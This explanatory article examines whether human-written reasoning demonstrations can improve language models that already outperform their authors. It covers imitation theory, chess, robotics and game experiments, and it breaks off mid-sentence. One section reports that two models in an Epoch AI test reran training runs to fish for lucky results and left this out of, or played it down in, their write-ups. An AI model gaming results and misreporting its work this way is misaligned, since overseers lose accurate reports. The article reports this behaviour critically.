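# Human-Written Reasoning as Training Data for Models That Reason Better Than Its Authors

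## What reasoning demonstrations are, and when a model has passed their authors

A reasoning demonstration is a worked example that a language model learns from. It contains a problem, the steps toward an answer, and the answer. People have written these examples for years, mostly in mathematics and programming. This clearly made sense while the authors were better at the problems than the models. By 2026, the strongest models were better than most of those authors at competition mathematics and much of programming, and it is unclear what human-written reasoning still adds to the models' training. The answer depends largely on what "better" means and what the writing is meant to change in the model.

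### One problem, written twice

Take a small exercise: find every positive integer n for which n + 3 divides n² + 5. A skilled person writing for other people might produce this:

> Since n² + 5 = (n + 3)(n − 3) + 14, the number n + 3 divides n² + 5 exactly when it divides 14. As n + 3 ≥ 4, it must be 7 or 14, so n = 4 or n = 11.

That is an expert solution, polished for human readers. The working behind it might have looked more like this:

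> I'll try small cases first. n = 1: 4 into 6, no. n = 2: 5 into 9, no. n = 3: 6 into 14, no. n = 4: 7 into 21, yes. n = 5: 8 into 30, no. n = 6: 9 into 41, no. Perhaps 4 is the only one, but I need a reason. n² + 5 doesn't factor over the integers, so I'll divide instead: n² + 5 = n(n + 3) − 3n + 5, and −3n + 5 = −3(n + 3) + 14. So the remainder is always 14, and n + 3 has to divide 14. That leaves 7 and 14, so n = 4 or n = 11. Checking 11, 14 goes into 126 nine times, so 4 was not the only one.

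Both versions are correct. The polished one opens with an identity without showing where it came from. A reader can check that line in seconds, but a learner who had to produce it unaided would have to guess. The longer version contains a wrong guess, a dead end, the long division that yields the identity, and a check. A reasoning model, which is trained to write at length before it answers, produces exploratory text like the longer version, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

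Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of training on written reasoning, divide the field's history along roughly this line. Earlier work trained models on one-way solutions, which follow a single logical path. Later work used traces that double back, reflect and try alternatives. They argue that in the one-way format a small early mistake grows along the chain, and the model has no practice in going back to fix it. Mathematicians publish the polished solution and discard their scratch work, so people have written the most in the format that shows the least exploration.

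### How a model learns from text

The starting point is usually a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then makes it more likely to reproduce a given set of examples. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a single example it comes to

$$\ell(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

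Here x is the problem and y is the example text, made up of the reasoning followed by the answer. The text has T tokens (words or pieces of words), and π_θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to each token given the problem and the preceding tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training lowers its average over the dataset. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

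This formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model will learn a flawed demonstration as readily as a sound one. The loss is concentrated where the author wrote something the model would not have written, which in the polished solution above is probably the opening identity. The distribution gap is how unlikely a text is under the model learning from it. A terse expert solution can have a large gap even when every line is easy to verify.

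Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. The model writes several solutions, a checker scores each one, and training makes the high scorers more likely. In its simplest form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where J is the expected score, R is the score of one attempt (say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise) and b is a baseline, commonly the average score over attempts at the same problem. The logarithm is the same one as in fine-tuning. What differs is who wrote y, and that each text now carries a weight for how well it did.

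Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, attribute most of the open progress in mathematical reasoning since DeepSeek-R1, which made this method popular, to using it on problems whose answers a program can check. But they also point out that models can reach correct answers through incorrect steps. In the exercise above, a trace that tried n = 1 to 20 and reported 4 and 11 would earn full marks without any argument that the list is complete.

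If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the baseline, the weights are all zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers account for this when they plan training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained its Nemotron model to write proofs. For reinforcement learning, the team kept only problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. That leaves out the problems it never solved, where somebody else's solution has the clearest use. Some methods in the survey by Yu and colleagues therefore use imitation for the problems a model fails completely and reinforcement learning for the ones it can solve.

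Training a model on text it wrote itself is on-policy learning, and training it on anyone else's text is off-policy, so human demonstrations are always off-policy. According to Yu and colleagues, training directly on off-policy expert text can damage abilities the model already had, and one common remedy is to replace the expert's text with the model's own correct solutions, or with rewrites the model produces when given a reference answer.

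The off-policy author can also be another model, and the procedure is then called distillation. For a second version of Nemotron, Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned on 414,890 model-generated examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, built around proof attempts by a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People supplied the problems, which came from a collection drawn from Art of Problem Solving, an online community of mathematics enthusiasts.

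### Counting successes over several attempts

Models answer with some randomness, so a single attempt is a noisy measure of what a model can do. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that a model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@10 of about 0.65.

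The choice of k can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves one problem 90% of the time and another never, while model B solves each of them 30% of the time. A leads on pass@1, 0.45 to 0.30, but B leads on pass@8, 0.94 to 0.50. Training that makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve will raise pass@1, but may leave pass@8 unchanged or even lower it. If training enables the model to solve a new problem, both scores rise. Whether demonstrations appear to help can therefore depend on which k is reported.

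### Three ways to be better than the author

A model may be better than a demonstration's author on average over some range of problems, on the particular problem demonstrated, or at judging whether a given solution is right. People often switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is rather different.

Whether models outperform their human authors on average is close to settled in contest mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got all 42 points. Seven of the 666 human contestants did too, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Two years earlier, Google's system had solved four of the six problems and taken two to three days. Google DeepMind and OpenAI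 each reached 35 points in 2025, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The contestants are all under 20 and work against the clock, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that a system has passed the older mathematicians who write model solutions without time pressure. Because 42 points is the maximum, the contest also cannot measure how far anyone's ability exceeds what its six problems require.

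An expert can still be ahead of a model on particular problems. The Nemotron system also entered the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It got full marks on four problems but only one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The seven students with perfect total scores had all proved Problem 3, which the system could not. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running models through long tasks, reports that models below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 in any of eighteen runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem on the exam. An expert's lead on a problem is therefore always over a particular model, and it may last only until the next release.

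If a model solves 80 problems out of 100 and an expert solves 60, the expert could still have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 problems the model failed. If the expert's success on a problem were unrelated to the model's, the expert would solve 12 of those 20 on average.

In many experiments on expert solutions, researchers run a model several times on a large set of problems, keep the ones it never solves, and train it on human solutions to those. This is a sensible place to look for an effect, but a gain on such problems is weak evidence of the gain on an ordinary mixture. Some of the failures are also bad luck. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will still fail four attempts in a row about 24% of the time, and a later success will then look like learning even if the training had no effect. A fair comparison gives the same extra attempts or training to a model that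 never sees the expert's text.

The usual argument is that a model should be better at grading than at solving, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Hard2Verify provides some support for this. In that study, human experts marked 200 solutions by three 2025 models, step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 had written only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but it distinguished correct solutions from flawed ones with a balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing gives 50%. Many weaker models did far worse because they marked nearly every step as correct.

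Human experts may still be better at grading proofs, though. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared expert and model grades for 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. People had planted errors in the solutions, which were graded on the contest's scale of 0 to 7. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, with large disagreements counting more. Two expert graders agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 in agreement with the experts, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The set is small. The models, which include Gemini 3 Pro, are also not the newest, so the gap may be narrower by now.

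The pattern of the errors seems more likely to last. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes cases in which a model grader almost entirely accepts a deeply flawed proof, and warns that such a grader may be unable to solve the problem itself. Nemotron's IMO results showed a milder version of this. Its internal graders, and later a separate jury of models, put its total at about 32 instead of 30, and the whole surplus came from Problems 3 and 6, the two that the system could not do.

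### A task where people still led

As late as October 2026, the comparison between models and people looked different in research, where problems, unlike those in contests, don't come with known answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published that month, describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In this method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

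Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short of the human method.

One published method is weak evidence for a general conclusion. The comparison also slightly favors people, because the human method was a success that someone chose to write up, and nobody counted the ideas that other researchers tried and dropped. In the terms above, this is a human lead on a particular problem, and it doesn't show that a typical researcher would have beaten the models with the same budget.

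### What a demonstration might change

In the Epoch AI test, both models also reran nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress, until random variation made a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

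That case showed three separate things that a demonstration could in principle affect. The first is accuracy, or how often the model gets the right answer or finds a method that works. The second is the form of the reasoning, including how long it is, whether it shows its dead ends, and whether a person can follow it. The reasoning in this case was clear enough for Owen and Bye to see what had happened, although Chen and colleagues note that a model's written steps and its final answer can disagree, so readable steps may not give the real grounds for an answer. The third is values, or what a model will and won't do to get a result, such as whether it will pass off noise as a finding.

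The fine-tuning loss sums over every token of the example, so it does not separate a step of algebra from a habit of phrasing or an admission that the experiment failed. A person who could not have invented the training method might still write a good example of reporting a null result honestly. It is an open question whether a stronger model would learn the honesty without also learning the author's mistakes. This question is closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's output does better than that supervisor.

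Each of the three needs its own measurement. A program can score final answers. Someone has to judge form by reading the traces or testing whether a reader can catch errors in them. Values are the hardest to measure. An honest report is little evidence of honesty if the model had nothing to gain from a false one, so a useful test has to include cases where a false report would have earned a better score.

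## Theory: when a learner can do better than the people it imitates

There is a simple argument that a model can't learn from people without also learning their mistakes. A perfect imitator would be right and wrong exactly as often as the author, so imitation can deliver at most the author's skill. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that the imitator is not generally intended to outperform the expert. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, makes the same point about a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. The method looks for a rule that tells the learner's behavior from the expert's, retrains the learner to pass as the expert under that rule, and repeats. The resulting learner can never score higher than the expert, and it copies every quirk that the rules can measure. The Chinese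 developer DeepSeek has also said that human examples cap performance.

The argument rests on an unstated premise that the learner makes the author's errors as often as the author does. Training does push a model toward this. But whoever runs the model afterwards can select from its possible outputs differently, and a model trained on many authors need not match any one of them.

### Lowering the temperature

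Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved both the cap and a way around it. In their setup, k experts answer questions, and a randomly chosen expert supplies the answer to each one. The learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. Its loss is then lowest when its probabilities equal the average of the experts' probabilities, and its expected score follows:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

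Here R is the average score, f̂ is the trained model and f_i is the i-th expert. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms the best expert. The model never does, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

This holds if the model's answers follow the probabilities it learned. In practice, developers often change those probabilities before drawing an answer, using a setting called temperature. The usual rule at temperature T is

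$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where p_i is the learned probability of option i and q_i is the probability of actually choosing it. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely options become more likely and unlikely ones fade.

Suppose that in some chess position the players find the best move half the time, and otherwise play one of five bad moves, each with probability 10%. An imitator that has learned these probabilities exactly also finds the best move 50% of the time at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability, which gives the best move a weight of 0.25 and each of the five bad moves 0.01. The model then plays the best move 0.25/0.30, or 83%, of the time. It improves because it samples less faithfully from the players' distribution, not because it has learned any more chess.

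The theorem uses a slightly different temperature formula, but under either one the model always chooses its most probable option in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show that a low enough temperature yields transcendence exactly when this top choice scores better on average than the best expert. The top choice is in effect the result of a vote among the experts. One careless expert can be enough if the errors are random slips around a correct answer, because the vote is then among that expert's own attempts. Transcendence is also possible with several experts who are each perfect in one area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of the areas.

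### The chess test

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on human games from a Lichess database of about a billion games. For each model, they kept only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average Lichess player is rated around 1500. The training text gave the moves and results of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

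At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. In a blog post of the same title, Zhang and Malach (2024) mention an earlier model, Maia 1, that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

The improvement came largely from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder, each at a different moment. Even at the lower temperature, the model was not a strong player, choosing Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

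The model trained on data capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were too uniform. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player by more than noise because the 1500 player lacks knowledge that the 2000 player has. As a check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

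That supports their explanation, though not very strongly. The measure covers mainly openings and endgames, since most middlegame positions occur only once, and it doesn't distinguish a variety of good moves from a variety of blunders. All three models also reached roughly the same level, so the limit could partly be what a network of this size can learn from lists of moves.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models scored better on a reading comprehension test at lower temperatures, but they compared each model only with itself, so this doesn't show that any model outperformed the people who wrote its training text. A chess position has a short list of moves, so votes for the best one can add up. But people can write a correct proof in thousands of ways, and choosing the most probable next word at each step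 may not lead to the most common conclusion. Sampling many complete solutions and taking the most frequent final answer is closer to the vote in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their method removed errors, and that they found no evidence of a model devising solutions that a human expert could not.

### When people share a mistake

A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60. Its average speed is 40 km/h, but many people will say 45. Asking more people won't help much, because they are all tempted by the same wrong answer.

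In the chess example, suppose instead that 50% of the players choose the same wrong move, 30% find the right one, and 20% choose another wrong move. At temperature 1, the imitator is right 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and accuracy falls to 0.09/0.38, or about 24%. Lowering the temperature, which removed scattered errors in the earlier case, makes this shared error more frequent.

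| Temperature | Right answer, scattered errors | Right answer, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) contains a theorem about the same problem in voting. It treats whatever the voters have in common as a hidden factor S, where p(S) is the chance that a voter is right given S. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that p(S) is below one half. If shared causes only add noise, the vote converges on the truth, but more slowly. If some questions mislead most of the group, the majority will get those wrong however large the group is. Correlation also limits how much extra voters add. If the correlation between any two voters is 0.1, then 100 of them are worth about nine independent voters, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

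*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. These models probably learned from much the same text, so the figures are weak evidence of how often human authors make the same mistakes. Authors who learned from the same textbooks, or who follow the same guidelines for writing demonstrations, would face a similar problem.

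### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to outperform every member of a group: skill denoising (its term for voting), skill selection and skill generalization.

Skill selection requires experts to write mostly about what they know. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, both score 60% on a test split evenly between the fields. If each writes half of the training text in each field, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, the imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, still at temperature 1. If each writes 20% of the text in their own field and 80% in the other's, it scores 42%.

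This doesn't contradict the cap theorem, which assumed that all experts contribute equally to every question. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption and show that, with two experts a and b, the model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

where r is each expert's expected score on question x and g is the probability that a given text about x came from that expert. In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

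This may hold quite often on the open internet. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. He adds that a model trained on commissioned demonstrations learns to predict one particular set of people, often paid raters who aren't experts, and may make less use of what specialists wrote elsewhere.

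In skill generalization, a learner combines what several experts know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues tested all three modes on an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and things linked by 54,500 facts. They simulated experts who each knew part of this world, had them write short paragraphs, and fine-tuned language models on those paragraphs. They invented the names, so the models had no earlier knowledge of the facts.

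In the denoising test, each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and believed a randomly chosen falsehood about each of the rest. With 100 experts, a model at temperature 0 answered over 80% of questions correctly, while at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. Diversity here came from the number of experts, because having more of them spread the errors over more wrong answers.

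In the test of selection, experts knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas, and a parameter α set how closely they kept to those areas when writing. At α = 1, they never wrote about areas they knew nothing about. At 0.8, the lowest value tested, they wrote down one in five of the facts they came across in such areas. Accuracy rose with α and came close to 100% with enough experts, but the tests covered only a narrow, favorable range of α. The simulated falsehoods also seem to have been random here, as before, so voting may account for part of the success.

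Generalization was much harder. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. The model had to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, gave about 20% accuracy. A model with a billion parameters reached 34% after training on 80,000 combined facts that each lay within a single expert's knowledge, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of such examples. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the combined facts had no effect.

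The largest gain came from letting the model write the intermediate answer first, in this case Galadron Abyss, which raised accuracy above 60%. As Abreu and colleagues note, this turns generalization back into selection, because some expert knows each step. The model had already learned nearly all the single facts, so without the written step it was failing to combine them. Of the results here, this one bears most directly on reasoning demonstrations, because a worked example that shows its intermediate steps can teach a model to join facts it has already learned.

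None of the three modes covers finding something that none of the experts know, which Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery and leave for others. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that imitation can lead to this too. Its example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets without working out the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later found the elliptical pattern in Brahe's data. A model that predicts such records well would have to represent something like Kepler's pattern, even if none of the people who wrote them knew it.

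Cunningham adds that the wording of the question would matter. If the model is asked where Venus will be on June 16, it should give the answer a person would give, but if it is asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus that day, it might give the true position. In 2023 he knew of no clear real case of this. Models have since overtaken most people in mathematics, but they did so with a lot of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how far imitation alone can go. The argument also relies on records of the world, whereas a demonstration records someone's thinking. If that thinking is flawed, the best prediction of it will include the flaws.

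### Imitators with different abilities

The results so far assume a learner that can match its examples perfectly. Christiano (2015), in *Against mimicry*, considers one that can't. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

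By several natural measures, the robot imitates the teacher best by failing every time. The robot can only stack slowly or fail. Slow success never occurs in the demonstrations, while failure occurs in 5% of them. Minimizing the fine-tuning loss also makes failure more likely, because failure is the only demonstrated behavior the robot can produce. The teacher wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, even though the demonstrations never show this.

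One reply, from the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, is that a good enough predictor will learn as much of what a person does as it is able to, and that asking it simply to solve the task is asking for a different kind of system. This is a fair defense of imitation when the learner is capable enough, but the objection still holds for the robot.

A learner that is stronger than its teacher has the same problem. It can reproduce both the teacher's successes and its failures, but the examples still don't contain the behavior people want. If the teacher fails at a problem, a correct solution counts as a poor imitation, so the learner's extra ability can go into copying mistakes more accurately. Another participant in the same discussion objects that an imitator has to put effort into modelling people's particular error tendencies, which a system trained on the task itself could ignore.

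Even a model that is stronger overall can be in the robot's position on a given step. The polished solution shown earlier opened with an algebraic identity. Suppose a model can find such identities, but only through a page of trial and error. If it learns from polished solutions, it may find it easier to state an identity confidently, as they do, than to state a correct one. The slow method that works for it is missing from the examples, as the robot's was.

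Chess offers direct evidence that a learner can copy errors it has the knowledge to avoid. The model Maia-2 predicts what players of a given rating will do, mistakes included. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which it blundered at a low rating setting but found the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time whatever the rating, so Maia-2 still represented threats internally when its moves failed to address them.

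The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy on these positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80% when they trained the layer only on the network's states at its highest rating setting, so the improvement didn't depend on training on the low-rated states. However, Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the result doesn't show that weak players' games alone would have taught it as much. Each retrained layer also worked for a particular concept and mostly did worse on others.

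Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a model trained on game records estimates the players' skill even without an explicit rating. The model played badly after openings of 20 random moves, possibly because such games resembled those of weak players. Adjusting its internal state toward high skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times in these games, but only slightly in normal ones. If language models treat written reasoning the same way, signs of a weak author could lead a model to write worse solutions than it is capable of.

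Christiano's main remedy is to train the learner on scores instead of training it to match the demonstrator. The scores can come from outcomes or from a rater's judgment of the actions, so this is essentially reinforcement learning. He also suggests, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, that demonstrators adapt to the learner. For example, if the robot can't stack quickly, the teacher can stack slowly. Demonstrators can also use AI systems themselves, which raises the cap on the learner's performance to what the person and the system can do together.

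### Which errors a stronger learner keeps

Theory suggests that a learner can avoid scattered errors, such as arithmetic slips, miscopied signs and lapses of attention, as long as the correct step is still the most common one. It can also avoid the errors people make outside their own fields, if those who know the subject write more about it. It will inherit an error that most authors share, and sampling at a low temperature will make that error more frequent. It will also inherit a lone author's settled habits, because the examples contain no more common alternative.

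These theorems don't require the learner to be stronger than its teachers. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a strong learner and an adequate one end up with the same probabilities. Strength matters when the imitation is incomplete. Suppose a model already gets some type of problem right 80% of the time, and its new demonstrations, which share an error, are right 30% of the time. If training stops when the model's probabilities are halfway between its original ones and those of the demonstrations, it will be right 55% of the time. That is 25 percentage points better than its teachers, but 25 points worse than before training. One theorem generalizes this by relating a strong model's gain over a weak supervisor to how much the two still disagree after training.

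Writers can share habits as well. Mathematicians rarely publish their scratch work, so most of their combined writing leaves out dead ends. A model that imitates them at a low temperature will leave out dead ends more consistently than they do.

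## Games and robots: how much the demonstrator's skill matters

Games and robotics are a good test of how much a learner depends on its demonstrators' skill, because researchers can replace one demonstrator with another, or remove people entirely, and count how often the learner succeeds. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks trained from scratch, which matters when comparing them with language models.

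### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people steer a simulated robot arm by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two beginners, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, a single experienced operator recorded 200. The resulting dataset, robomimic, includes only successful attempts from the six operators, according to *Drifting Field Policy* (2026), a later paper that uses it. The weaker operators' recordings therefore differ from the experienced operators' mainly in being slower and clumsier.

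One task was to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The researchers trained one imitator that based each movement on the current situation alone, and another that also used a memory of what had happened so far.

| Demonstrators | Recordings | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two beginners | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27% | 45% |
| Two experienced | 100 | 59% | 66% |
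| Beginners and adequate | 200 | 29% | 55% |
| Beginners and experienced | 200 | 47% | 73% |
| All six | 300 | 53% | 78% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 79% | 84% |

Skill mattered more than quantity. Both imitators learned more from 100 recordings by the experienced pair than from 200 by the other four people. Adding beginners' recordings to good ones hurt the imitator without memory but helped the one with memory. A likely reason is that a few seconds of movement show whether the operator is a beginner, while a single snapshot doesn't. The chess model described earlier similarly estimated players' skill from their moves.

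The single operator's data were more uniform as well as more skilled, so the last row can't separate the effects of skill and uniformity. The success rates are also on the high side, because Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best version of the network from each training run. Choosing the version with the lowest imitation loss on held-out recordings gave success rates 10% to 100% lower, so the version that best predicted the operators' actions was often not the best at the task.

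Telling the learner which attempts succeeded did not solve the problem of bad demonstrations when Mandlekar and colleagues tested it on a task in which a robot arm puts a can in a bin. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one success and one failure, in which the can was tossed outside the bin. BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that uses only recorded attempts and their scores, succeeded 45% of the time. The imitator without memory, which copied good and bad attempts alike, succeeded 64% of the time. BCQ had, however, done well on mixed-quality data from machines. Researchers still use the human recordings to test newer reinforcement learning methods of this kind, such as *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

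### Inferring the goal from poor play

Even a clumsy demonstrator usually has a goal, and a learner that infers that goal can pursue it more skillfully than the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method based on this idea. It needs recordings ranked from worst to best, but no scores.

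T-REX first trains a network to assign a reward to every state, such as a single screen of a video game. It draws two clips from differently ranked recordings, adds up the rewards in each, and adjusts the network until the clip from the better recording has the higher total. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{e^{B}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}$$

where B is the total predicted reward of the clip from the better recording and A that of the clip from the worse one. If A is 2 and B is 3, the network gives the correct order a probability of 0.73, and training pushes that up. A second network then learns to play by reinforcement learning, with the predicted reward in place of the real score.

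A policy trained on a learned reward can outperform the best demonstration because the reward network can give higher values to states that no demonstration reached. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest value to a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Results were also mixed when the demonstrations came from human novices. T-REX far exceeded the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse than the novices in Ms. Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Hero, Ms. Pacman and Montezuma's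 Revenge all involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

The rankings in these tests came from the true scores. Another test used rankings from paid online workers, who had to recognise better play but didn't have to play well themselves. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, even though the workers often got the order wrong. In the racing game Enduro, they were right only 59% of the time and the method failed completely.

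*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. D-REX first trains an imitator of the demonstrator, then makes it play with more and more random moves mixed in. More randomness should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks the results by the amount of randomness. T-REX then learns a reward function from that ranking and trains a player to maximize it. D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs.

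They also proved a condition under which a learner is sure to do better than its demonstrator on average:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

J(π\*) is the best achievable expected score and J(𝒟) is the average score of the demonstrations. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the learner's behavior remains from the best possible, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and γ is the factor by which each later step counts less. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side, so the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best score by more than 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real learners may succeed without meeting it. It still shows why poor demonstrators are easier to surpass, since a strong one leaves so little room for improvement that the learned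 reward has to be very accurate.

A higher score does not always mean the agent did what the demonstrator wanted. In Q\*bert, D-REX averaged 22,544 points, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, because it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not steadily worsen performance in more complex tasks, and that D-REX treats its demonstrators as equally skilled. It proposes estimating each demonstrator's expertise from the data instead.

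### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved through reinforcement learning, and during play it searched ahead through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

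AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but of its own search. In each position it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually pointed to a better move than the network's first guess. Training then minimised

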